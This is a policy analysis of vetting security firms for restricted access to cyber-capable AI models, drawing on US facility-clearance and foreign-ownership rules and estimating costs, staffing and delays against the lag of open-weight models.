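The United States briefly tried to build a national register of company owners. Under a rule that took effect in January 2024, about 32 million companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. After court challenges, the Treasury stopped enforcing the rule against US companies in March 2025 and exempted them later that month.

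FinCEN made the exemption from beneficial ownership reporting permanent in August 2026. Only about 20,000 companies must still report, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. All are foreign companies registered to do business in the United States. FinCEN also plans to delete the information it already has on US companies and US persons.

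The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) described the old requirement as a burden on law-abiding businesses and said that removing it would not compromise national security. However, the exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it, so a company formed in California with a Chinese majority owner does not have to report its ownership.

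AI providers have lost less than a reader might infer from these numbers, because they could never search the register. The law reserved it mainly for government authorities and for banks that had their customers' consent. State records often don't help much either. Delaware, for example, does not ask a limited liability company to name its owners when it forms.

Banks must still collect some ownership information when a company opens an account, although FinCEN has said it must revise that rule. A provider could ask Marlow Gate for a copy of what it told its bank. But the rule generally covers only people who own at least 25 percent of a company, plus one person who controls it, so a fund with 12 percent and a board seat might not appear in that copy.

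A provider would therefore have to rely mostly on the customer's own answers and documents.

### Sponsorship

A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance. An AI provider could similarly ask one of Marlow Gate's clients, such as a bank, to confirm that it had hired the firm and authorised the tests.

This check works only if the sponsor is real and has something to lose. Otherwise, a gang could register a second company to pose as its client. A provider could solve this by accepting only sponsors it had already vetted, much as a cleared contractor can sponsor another company.

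Requiring every customer to have a sponsor would be a mistake, because a software maker looking for flaws in its own products has no client, and a large security company might refuse to sponsor a rival. Anthropic treats a client reference as one of several kinds of evidence, which seems a better approach. OpenAI also plans to reach small infrastructure operators through organisations that already know them, such as security vendors and industry bodies, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

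### Ownership disclosure

Anthropic's sales policy bars firms under Chinese control, but its published list of what applicants should prepare for its security programme does not ask who owns them. Adding the question would close an obvious gap at little cost. A provider would not need the whole SF 328. It could ask:

- who owns at least 5 percent of the firm, including owners further up the chain
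- who can appoint directors or veto important decisions
- who could take over the firm if it failed to repay a debt
- whether a government controls any of these people or organisations

An honest firm's answers to these questions would reveal a dangerous owner, and many such firms may never have considered that their owner could be a problem. A dishonest firm could lie, but the provider would have clear grounds to end the contract if it found out.

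The provider would also have to say which owners it considers dangerous, because many of its honest customers are foreign. Anthropic's list of unsupported regions is a workable starting point, though it would miss a criminal group based in a supported country such as the United States.

### Responsible officers

A provider could require each customer to name a senior executive who is accountable for the customer's access and a security officer who manages it. The provider would then know whom to call about a suspicious request, and the chief executive could not easily blame a junior tester.

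Both large providers already do part of this. Anthropic asks some applicants to name the head of their testing team. OpenAI advises firms to name the person who will run the first project and the person who will review it. Neither provider can investigate these people as the government investigates a facility security officer. An identity check would show that Marlow Gate's operations director is a real person, but not that the director owes money to a foreign broker.

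The provider has one advantage over the government here, because it keeps its own logs, which even a senior insider like the thief at Trenchant could not alter. The provider could send regular summaries of unusual use to two people at the firm who do not report to each other.

### Outside directors

Outside directors are the part of the clearance model least suited to AI customers. Under a special security agreement (SSA), DCSA's authority supports these directors, and an AI provider has no comparable authority. If a provider approved directors, it would gain influence over companies that might compete with it or buy from its rivals. Few owners would give up board seats for a software subscription. GAO's examples of passive directors also suggest that some directors would do little even if the owner agreed to appoint them.

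A provider could still give some credit to a firm that already has an SSA or a proxy agreement. It should not give full credit, because a foreign parent could obey an SSA and still ask its subsidiary for flaws that an AI model had found in commercial software.

For a large group with one risky owner, a separate subsidiary might be more practical. The group could give the subsidiary its own managers and let only the subsidiary use the AI model. The provider would still have to ask who has the power to replace those managers.

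### Separation from a parent company

Under a mitigation agreement, a company may have to keep its email and computer networks separate from its parent's. AI providers can enforce some of this separation in software. Anthropic's Red Team Access, for example, is for accounts on the customer's own internet domain, so an engineer at Marlow Gate's Dutch parent could not log in with an email address from the parent's domain.

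These controls cover the model but not what happens to its answers. If Marlow Gate saved its reports on a drive shared with its Dutch parent, the parent could read about every flaw without using the model. A provider could require customers to keep unpatched flaws on systems that their parents cannot reach, but the provider would have to rely on customers to comply because it cannot see their drives.

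A blanket rule would also do harm, because if Marlow Gate found a serious flaw in the Dutch group's own product, the group would need to know immediately. The rule should restrict findings about other people's systems but let the parent receive findings about its own.

### Change reports

Cleared companies must report changes in their ownership and senior staff. A similar duty would suit AI customers because reporting takes an honest firm very little effort and ownership can change quickly. OpenAI already requires customers to report material changes to their application answers, so it might only need to add questions about owners to the application.

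The provider would have to decide how early a customer must report a takeover. A cleared company must report takeover talks, but a commercial firm may be unwilling to reveal a secret deal to its AI provider, especially if the provider might want to buy the same company. The contract could instead require notice before the deal closes, so that the provider has time to suspend access before the new owner takes over.

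The duty should also cover changes that leave the shareholder list untouched, such as a new veto or a loan secured against the shares.

### Yearly reviews

An AI provider can learn a lot about a customer without visiting it, because the customer does the sensitive work on the provider's own system. If Marlow Gate had said in its application that it would test banks, but spent the summer asking about the controls of a Baltimore water plant, the provider could see the mismatch and ask why.

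The logs would not show whether the water company had agreed to the test. Once a year, a provider could choose ten projects at random and ask the firm to show the client's written permission for each. If the firm chose the projects, it could send its ten best files. The provider could also ask the firm to confirm its owners, officers and users.

A yearly review of AI customers would depend on the provider keeping records and having enough people to read them. DCSA's backlog shows that required reviews can fall behind schedule.

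### Revocation

A provider needs less proof than the government does to end a customer's access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI's terms give it even broader discretion.

A company with an invalidated clearance can sometimes finish its existing contracts, and this feature of the clearance system is worth copying. A provider could block Marlow Gate from new projects while letting it finish helping a hospital recover from an attack. If the provider believed the firm itself was hostile, it would have to cut off all access.

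Revocation by one AI provider also has less effect than revocation in the clearance system, where agencies normally accept each other's findings. A firm that OpenAI removed could apply to Anthropic the next day or download an open model that no company can switch off.

### Firms outside the United States

The NISP cannot clear a company organised under foreign law, so allied governments rely on each other's clearances. The United States has general security agreements with many countries, in which each side promises to protect the other's classified information. Some of these countries also have industrial security agreements or annexes that cover private companies.

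Suppose a US contractor wants to share Secret drawings with a firm in Munich. DCSA asks Germany's economics ministry, which is responsible for security in private companies, to confirm that the firm has a clearance at the right level. The US government must also authorise the transfer, and the drawings normally travel through official channels. The German government inspects the Munich firm, so DCSA does not.

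Britain has its own facility clearance for companies that hold material classified as Secret or above on their premises. Officials consider foreign ownership before they grant it. A separate law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, requires buyers to get government approval before they take more than 25 percent of a company in certain sensitive fields, including defence and AI.

Australia vets contractors through its Defence Industry Security Program. Applicants must declare foreign ownership, control and influence, and the defence department can require measures to reduce the risk. Since reforms in 2019, companies have been able to apply without a defence contract, so in that respect the Australian programme is closer to what an AI provider needs.

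AI providers cannot join these agreements, and most foreign security firms have no clearance for an agreement to recognise. But a provider could still rely on another country's checks. Anthropic already accepts accreditation under CHECK, a British government scheme for penetration testers, as evidence of a firm's expertise. A provider can also look up who owns a British company, because Britain publishes the names of people who hold more than 25 percent, and this may make a British firm easier to check than one in Delaware.

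Foreign firms had little access at first. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) found in June that the UK and EU had been given or offered access, while most of the world still had none. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* promised to include overseas organisations in later rounds too.

### Four firms under three sets of rules

Four hypothetical firms show how differently the systems treat ownership. All four do genuine security work, and each would have a sponsor if it wanted a facility clearance.

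- Alder is a start-up in Texas. A fund in Singapore owns 12 percent of it.
- Birch is a Virginia company that belongs entirely to a French electronics group.
- Cedar is a California company. A Chinese manufacturer owns 60 percent of it.
- Dorn is a German company with no business registered in the United States.

| Firm | NISP | OpenAI's published terms | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
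| Alder | Can probably get a clearance, perhaps with a board resolution | Can apply | Allowed, unless someone in an unsupported region controls it |
| Birch | Needs an SSA, proxy agreement or voting trust | Can apply | Allowed |
| Cedar | Very unlikely to get a clearance | Can apply, unless another rule excludes it | Barred |
| Dorn | Ineligible | Can apply | Allowed, unless someone in an unsupported region controls it |

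Alder would have to report the Singapore fund on the SF 328. If the fund could not appoint a director, a board resolution might be enough. If it had a board seat, DCSA could ask for a security control agreement. Anthropic would allow a 12 percent owner, even one from China, if it had no special rights that gave it control. But Alder might still not qualify for Red Team Access, because without accreditation or other recognised proof of its work, it would need a business registration at least a year old.

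DCSA and the two AI providers differ most in how they would treat Birch. Its French parent could appoint the whole board, so DCSA would insist on one of the strongest mitigation instruments. Neither provider's published rules would require any change to the board. Birch's approval would not cover its parent, though, and the group's engineers in France would need their own approval.

The NISP does not automatically exclude Chinese owners, but DCSA considers a foreign country's record of espionage and would probably decide that no agreement could make Cedar safe. Anthropic reaches the same result because the Chinese manufacturer owns 60 percent of Cedar, which is more than half. If the manufacturer cut its stake to 45 percent, Anthropic would have to decide whether the manufacturer still controlled Cedar.

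OpenAI's published terms do not exclude Cedar for its ownership. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists where people can use the service, and it includes the United States but not China. The security programme's terms forbid assistance to sanctioned organisations, which would matter if the manufacturer were on a sanctions list. OpenAI checks eligibility and suitability itself, so it might well refuse Cedar, but Cedar could not tell this from the terms.

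Dorn could hold a German clearance and still be ineligible for an American one. Both AI providers sell to customers in Germany, so Dorn can apply to them like anyone else. But its access would be less secure than Alder's, because the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 covered every foreign person, and a similar order could cut Dorn off again through no fault of its own.

### Proposals for tiered access

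Policy researchers have proposed tiers based mainly on how dangerous a capability is and how much a defender needs it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls this differential access. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches:

- Promote access: developers spread lower-risk capabilities widely and encourage important defenders to use them.
- Manage access: developers control who gets medium-risk capabilities and give some defenders priority.
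- Deny by default: developers restrict the riskiest capabilities to selected defenders.

Clearance-style vetting would make the most sense for the last group. It would be excessive for a tool that helps a shop find mistakes in its website.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to set its own strategy for access to AI models. A task force would identify the agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators that most need access, and officials would then negotiate agreements with AI companies to secure it. They warn that the approved organisations will themselves become targets for anyone who wants the models, but they do not discuss who owns those organisations. A water company could be among those that most need access and still have an owner who should worry the AI company providing it.

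CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* adds that access programmes need a fast way to decide which flaws matter most and fix them. A provider that spent all its effort choosing customers could leave those customers with thousands of flaws and no one to fix them.

### Does vetting favour large companies?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that tiered access protects large companies from competition. To get approval, a start-up has to take money from its product to pay for lawyers and lobbyists that a large firm can easily afford. The institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* notes that Anthropic's first partners were mostly large, well-known companies and that many of OpenAI's early choices were the same companies.

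Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos model. Axios observed that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. An AI company that chooses its customers therefore helps determine which security companies succeed.

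R Street also doubts that the restrictions stop attackers. It cites a test in which Aisle, a start-up that repairs software flaws, gave eight cheap open models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. All eight detected it. The test shows that small models can recognise a serious flaw in code that has already been picked out for them, but finding the same flaw in a whole operating system is much harder.

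In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) accept that managed access divides defenders into haves and have-nots, but defend it as a temporary measure that gives software makers time to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Judging by past trends, they estimate that open models lag the best models by about eight months. If they are right, a six-month vetting process could use up most of the head start it was meant to protect.

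The two sides differ most over patching. R Street expects wide access to help defenders more than attackers, because a bank can scan its private source code and fix a flaw permanently, while an attacker has to work from outside. Ee and Kraprayoon reply that AI finds flaws faster than people can test and install repairs. A small hospital with one technician may gain nothing from learning about 300 flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to help weaker organisations with staff, money and ready-made tools as well as access.

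AI companies have also begun to offer ways around the problem. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, without being able to send it requests directly. Anthropic considers this much less risky than open-ended access, so it can serve many firms that it has not vetted in depth. But this arrangement is poorly suited to a penetration tester like Marlow Gate, which needs to write exploits.

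Subsidies can help with the price, but they do not help a firm that cannot pass the checks. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers to seek cheaper access.

Ownership questions could be especially burdensome for a venture-backed start-up, because it would need information from its venture funds and could not force them to provide it. A provider could let each fund send the names of its own investors directly to the company that does the checking, so that neither the start-up nor the provider's sales staff would see them.

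## What would clearance-style vetting of AI customers cost?

A simple ownership form might cost an AI provider and its 500 customer firms about $2 million in total. Adding yearly reviews would raise the total to about $6 million, and adding full mitigation for one firm in twenty would raise it to about $29 million. These estimates are rough because companies rarely publish what they spend on the clearance system, although the government does. Delay could be a bigger problem than money, since many cleared companies waited longer for their clearances than it takes for a comparable AI model to become free to download.

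### What the government spends

DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. That covers staff, contractors and work on its data system, but not training. The agency spent $102.8 million two years earlier. DCSA officials attributed the increase partly to early work on a replacement data system and partly to new full-time posts.

The 2025 figure averages about $13,000 per facility across 12,500 facilities, but the cost of overseeing a particular facility can be much higher or lower. In a day, one DCSA representative can review a small company that stores no classified material, while a large plant may need a team for much longer.

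The $163.2 million also leaves out background investigations. In the years up to 2023, DCSA spent $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year vetting people, including government employees. An AI provider would avoid most of that cost because it has no power to investigate a customer's staff in this way.

### What companies spend on the form

In its 2026 Federal Register proposal to vet contractors that hold no classified information, the Defense Department estimates the paperwork burden of the SF 328, the form for reporting foreign ownership, at $7,352,560. It adds $712,281 for the online system through which companies file the form. The department does not estimate the cost of mitigation, the measures that restrain a foreign owner, because mitigation is outside the proposal's scope.

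Even the paperwork figure looks low. The department says the form takes an average of 100 minutes, but companies told MITRE that the new version took between 3 and 300 hours, with an average of 138. Elsewhere in the proposal, the department values an employee's time at $66.23 an hour, so 138 hours would cost about $9,100. If a tenth of the 37,740 companies that the rule might affect took that long, they would spend about $34 million in total.

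MITRE's average is probably too high for a typical company because of how MITRE gathered its data. The Defense Department's security policy office commissioned the study, and MITRE collected evidence from industry between July and November 2025 through interviews, questionnaires and focus groups. It heard from 105 organisations. It describes its findings as based on the experiences of 6,734 companies because it also counts the 6,629 represented by the security service providers and industry councils in the sample.

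The findings on foreign ownership come from just 21 companies and experts, including 11 companies with mitigation agreements. MITRE promised not to identify participants, which let them speak frankly about customers they depend on. But participants had an interest in lighter rules, and MITRE interviewed few officials who could have given the other side. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of costs companies face, but weaker evidence of their usual size.

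### What mitigation costs

Companies told MITRE that outside directors and government security committees are expensive, but dollar figures are hard to find. GAO's 1996 report mentioned a proxy holder's fee of $50,000 a year. Three directors at that rate would have cost $150,000 a year, and fees have presumably risen since.

A company also pays to separate itself from its parent. It must monitor and filter emails between the two, and some companies said this pushed them towards Microsoft products that cost more than the ones they would have chosen. Most of the companies with agreements said the electronic communications plan duplicated work they already did for a separate Defense Department cybersecurity certificate. The affiliated operations plan, which covers shared services, typically takes six months to write and needs input from managers, affiliates and lawyers.

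Some of the burden is inconvenience. Companies reported needing DCSA's approval to link to their parent's website, hold a joint marketing event or let the parent's sales team follow up on enquiries. They had to name each employee they shared with the parent, and some of those employees left before approval arrived.

Companies with agreements also said they lost business because customers saw foreign ownership as a risk and ignored the protections. This claim is hard to verify because a customer who rejects a supplier for this reason is unlikely to say so.

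Nobody seems to have a reliable total for what the Defense Department and industry spend on protecting classified information. In November 2024 the department told the programme's advisory committee, NISPPAC, that it was trying again to add this up, according to the committee's minutes.

### How long companies wait

According to the same minutes, companies waited an average of 68 days between submitting their package and receiving a facility clearance in October 2024. DCSA had 310 packages outstanding. MITRE reported a much longer average of 40 weeks, or 280 days, from submitting the SF 328 to final approval. Three participants said it took about two years.

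Both figures may be right. DCSA's covers a single month and companies of all kinds, most of which have little foreign ownership. MITRE's sample probably overrepresents companies with complicated ownership.

Companies under foreign influence wait longest. Participants said a new one could take up to three years to get a clearance. DCSA can let a company start work under an interim letter, but companies then often waited several months to more than two years for the final agreement. The interim rules can be stricter than the final ones. One company could not obtain commercial technology from its own parent for over a year. Another waited 19 months for an updated proxy agreement whose changes were mostly administrative.

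Senior officers also need personnel clearances. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, these took 227 days for Top Secret and 156 days for Secret, counting only the fastest 90 percent of industry cases, according to the news site ClearanceJobs. The third-quarter figures were 243 and 197 days, but ClearanceJobs cautions against comparing the two quarters directly. DCSA had by then started averaging all cases, so some of the increase comes from including the slowest ones. Most of the time is now spent on the decision, which took 126 days for Top Secret after a 97-day investigation.

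These figures warrant some caution. GAO separately audited clearance data from across the government and found that more than 60 percent of the data it reviewed were unreliable.

About 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, an official told the advisory committee in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Nearly all of the delay therefore falls on applicants the government goes on to approve, though the process may still deter dangerous people from applying.

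### Why packages come back

DCSA gave the advisory committee two main reasons for rejecting packages. In 73 percent of rejected packages, information was missing or wrong on the DD-254, the form that sets out a classified contract's security requirements. In 63 percent, the company's documents contradicted each other or online databases, so at least 36 percent had both problems.

The contracting agency or prime contractor normally prepares the DD-254, so many applicants were waiting because of someone else's mistake. An AI provider has no such form and would avoid the most common fault, but contradictory documents would still be a problem. If Marlow Gate applied under its trading name and sent a certificate in its legal name, somebody would have to resolve the mismatch.

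Government interviewees told MITRE that more than half of first submissions had errors or gaps. Companies did not dispute this, but complained that DCSA reported the errors a few at a time, so each correction led to another request.

Slow processing can also leave DCSA with outdated information about companies' owners and managers. Some companies told MITRE that, because DCSA's system accepts only one change at a time, they held back reports until they had several changes to submit together.

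### What MITRE would change

MITRE made 155 recommendations on everything from secure rooms to contracts. It concluded that the government should keep its foreign-ownership requirements but apply them faster and more flexibly. Several of its ideas would also suit an AI provider:

- Software checks each form on arrival and lists every error at once.
- A company can report a new change while an earlier one is still under review.
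- The vetting agency keeps a register of investment funds it has already examined, so that every start-up a fund invests in does not have to collect the same information.
- The company's own security committee approves low-risk changes and simply notifies the agency.
- The agency accepts evidence from other security certificates where the requirements overlap.

MITRE also wants the Defense Department to fund a study of whether mitigation agreements reduce risk enough to justify their cost. DCSA has a lot of relevant data, but MITRE says nobody has analyzed it comprehensively. A provider that copied these agreements would be adopting an expensive measure with unknown benefits.

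Reviewers also need to understand the work a company does. MITRE describes a space company that was told to build two launch pads, one for government payloads and one for commercial ones. The company refused because nobody in the industry builds two identical pads for the same rocket. A reviewer who knew little about penetration testing could make similarly expensive demands of Marlow Gate.

The Defense Department said in March 2026 that it would work through MITRE's and GAO's recommendations together. DCSA aims to vet 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving their packages, and the rest within 30. It wants companies to put any mitigation in place within an average of 45 days. If it meets these targets, the clearance process will be much faster than MITRE's participants described.

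### An estimate for 500 firms

Suppose an AI provider has 500 customer firms with privileged AI security access. It could choose one of three levels of vetting:

1. Every firm completes an ownership form.
2. Every firm completes the form and has a yearly review.
3. Every firm does both, and a minority with risky owners also accept full mitigation, including outside directors and separate networks.

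The estimate values everyone's time at $150 an hour, to allow for lawyers, overheads and ownership databases. A full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year and therefore costs $240,000. The other assumptions are:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's hours on the form | 3 | 20 | 138 |
| Provider's hours checking the form | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| Customer's hours on a yearly review | 5 | 20 | 60 |
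| Provider's hours on a yearly review | 8 | 30 | 80 |
| Firms that need full mitigation | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Three outside directors, per mitigated firm | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Extra security staff, per mitigated firm | $120,000 | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| Separate networks, per mitigated firm | $50,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Replacing the parent's services, per mitigated firm | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
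| Provider's hours on each mitigation agreement | 100 | 300 | 800 |

A few of these numbers have sources. The 3 and 138 hours are MITRE's minimum and average for the SF 328, and the 8 hours match GAO's example of a one-day review. The low figure for directors uses the old $50,000 fee. The 15 firms are 3 percent of 500, which is roughly the share of cleared companies that have mitigation agreements. The rest are guesses, and a provider could replace them with its own figures.

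The results for the first year are below, with the range from all the low assumptions to all the high ones in brackets.

| Level of vetting | Provider's cost | Customers' combined cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | $0.6 million (0.2–1.8) | $1.5 million (0.2–10.4) | $2.1 million (0.4–12.2) |
| Form and yearly review | $2.9 million (0.8–7.8) | $3.0 million (0.6–14.9) | $5.9 million (1.4–22.7) |
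| Both, plus mitigation for a minority | $4 million (1–14) | $25 million (6–111) | $29 million (7–125) |

The true cost is unlikely to be near either end of its range, because that would require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. Later years should cost less, since most firms would only need to update their forms. The totals leave out lost business and the cost of delay.

Mitigation accounts for most of the cost of the third level. In the middle estimate, 25 firms pay $22 million of the customers' $25 million, or $890,000 each. If Marlow Gate had annual revenue of $8 million, its share would be 11 percent of that revenue. Its Dutch owner would almost certainly give up the AI model rather than pay. The other two levels cost a firm $3,000 and $6,000, which many could afford.

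### Would the provider have enough staff?

In the middle estimate, the provider needs about 12 people for the forms and yearly reviews. By comparison, DCSA completed about 14 reviews per field staff member in fiscal 2025. At that rate, 500 yearly reviews would need about 36 people.

That is probably too many people for an AI provider. DCSA's field staff also inspect vaults, approve classified computers and advise companies, while a provider can do much of its checking from its own logs. DCSA's understaffed centre for companies that store no classified material is a closer match. At its ratio of one person for every 86 facilities, vetting 500 firms would take about six people.

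Twelve therefore looks reasonable. The low estimate allows only three people, half the centre's already inadequate staffing, so a provider that budgeted for it would probably have a backlog.

### Vetting time and open models

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models at security work by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that holds, a provider that restricts a new model can expect a comparable one to be freely available after about that long.

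Vetting has to finish within that period to give defenders a head start. The table shows how much of the period would be left for an honest firm that applied on the day a model came out, if vetting took as long as various existing processes.

| Process | Wait in days | Head start left in days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's target for Defense Access | 2 | 181–211 |
| Anthropic's target for Red Team Access | 14 | 169–199 |
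| Average facility clearance, October 2024 | 68 | 115–145 |
| Secret personnel clearance, early fiscal 2026 | 156 | 27–57 |
| Top Secret personnel clearance, early fiscal 2026 | 227 | None |
| SF 328 approval, MITRE's average | 280 | None |

A firm that waited 280 days would get access two to three months after criminals could download a similar model. Even if the lag were eight months (about 243 days), as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, the firm would still get access later than criminals could.

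The gap also limits what a refusal achieves. If a provider turns away a firm with a hostile owner, the owner can use an open model of similar ability six or seven months later. The delay still helps defenders, but spending two years negotiating a mitigation agreement for access to one model would make little sense.

Slow vetting makes more sense if the approval lasts. The best models keep improving, so an owner that relies on open models stays six or seven months behind. If Marlow Gate waited 40 weeks once and its approval then covered each new model, it would lose its head start on the first model but keep it on later ones. Repeating the whole process for every model would remove this benefit. A provider would do better to vet the firm once, ask each year what has changed, and reserve new reviews for unusually dangerous models.

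A provider could also shorten the wait by giving a firm limited access during the review, as Anthropic already does for some applicants. A hostile firm might misuse that access, so the provider would have to withhold its most dangerous tools.

### Who would pay?

The provider would pay its own reviewers and could then pass the cost on through its prices. With yearly reviews, the middle estimate is $5,700 per customer. A fee of that size would be negligible for a large bank, but it would add more than a quarter to the bill of a small firm that spent $20,000 a year on the model.

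If the provider absorbed the cost instead, it would have a reason to avoid small customers. It might also be tempted to vet customers too lightly, because each approval brings in revenue and each investigation costs money. DCSA does not have this conflict, since it earns nothing from the companies it approves.

Customers would pay for their own paperwork and lawyers. Security firms would try to recover the money from their clients, so hospitals and water companies would pay some of the cost. Government subsidies could help those clients, but taxpayers would then pay for a private company's customer checks.

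Providers could save money by sharing vetting results, since many firms will want access to more than one company's models. The government's experience suggests that this would be difficult. Six respondents told MITRE that agencies had not accepted each other's decisions on foreign ownership, and only three reported success. The CIA carries out its own foreign-ownership reviews, although it uses DCSA's documents to support them. Rival AI companies may trust each other even less, and they would need each customer's permission to share its ownership records.

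### What defenders lose while they wait

A single slow step in vetting can be expensive. An Air Force pilot program cut the time needed to give contractors access to certain intelligence information by 60 to 80 percent. A Defense Department official told the advisory committee that this recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. An AI customer would usually lose less, because its staff could keep working with ordinary tools while they waited.

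Some firms would try to avoid the wait. MITRE describes a company that already had approval from an intelligence agency but was stuck in DCSA's process. The company put about 25 employees through personnel clearances with its intelligence sponsors so that they could start Defense Department work. Most of them had to take polygraph tests that the department did not require. A security firm waiting for an AI provider's approval could be tempted to borrow an approved firm's login or switch to an open model that nobody monitors.

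The most serious loss is time to find and fix flaws. Members of Project Glasswing found an average of about 645 verified flaws each between April and July 2026. Large software makers probably account for most of these, so a small firm would likely find far fewer. But if Marlow Gate wanted to test a hospital's network with a new model, a two-week approval would leave it about six months to look for weaknesses before intruders could download a similar model. If approval took 40 weeks, intruders could start looking before Marlow Gate did.
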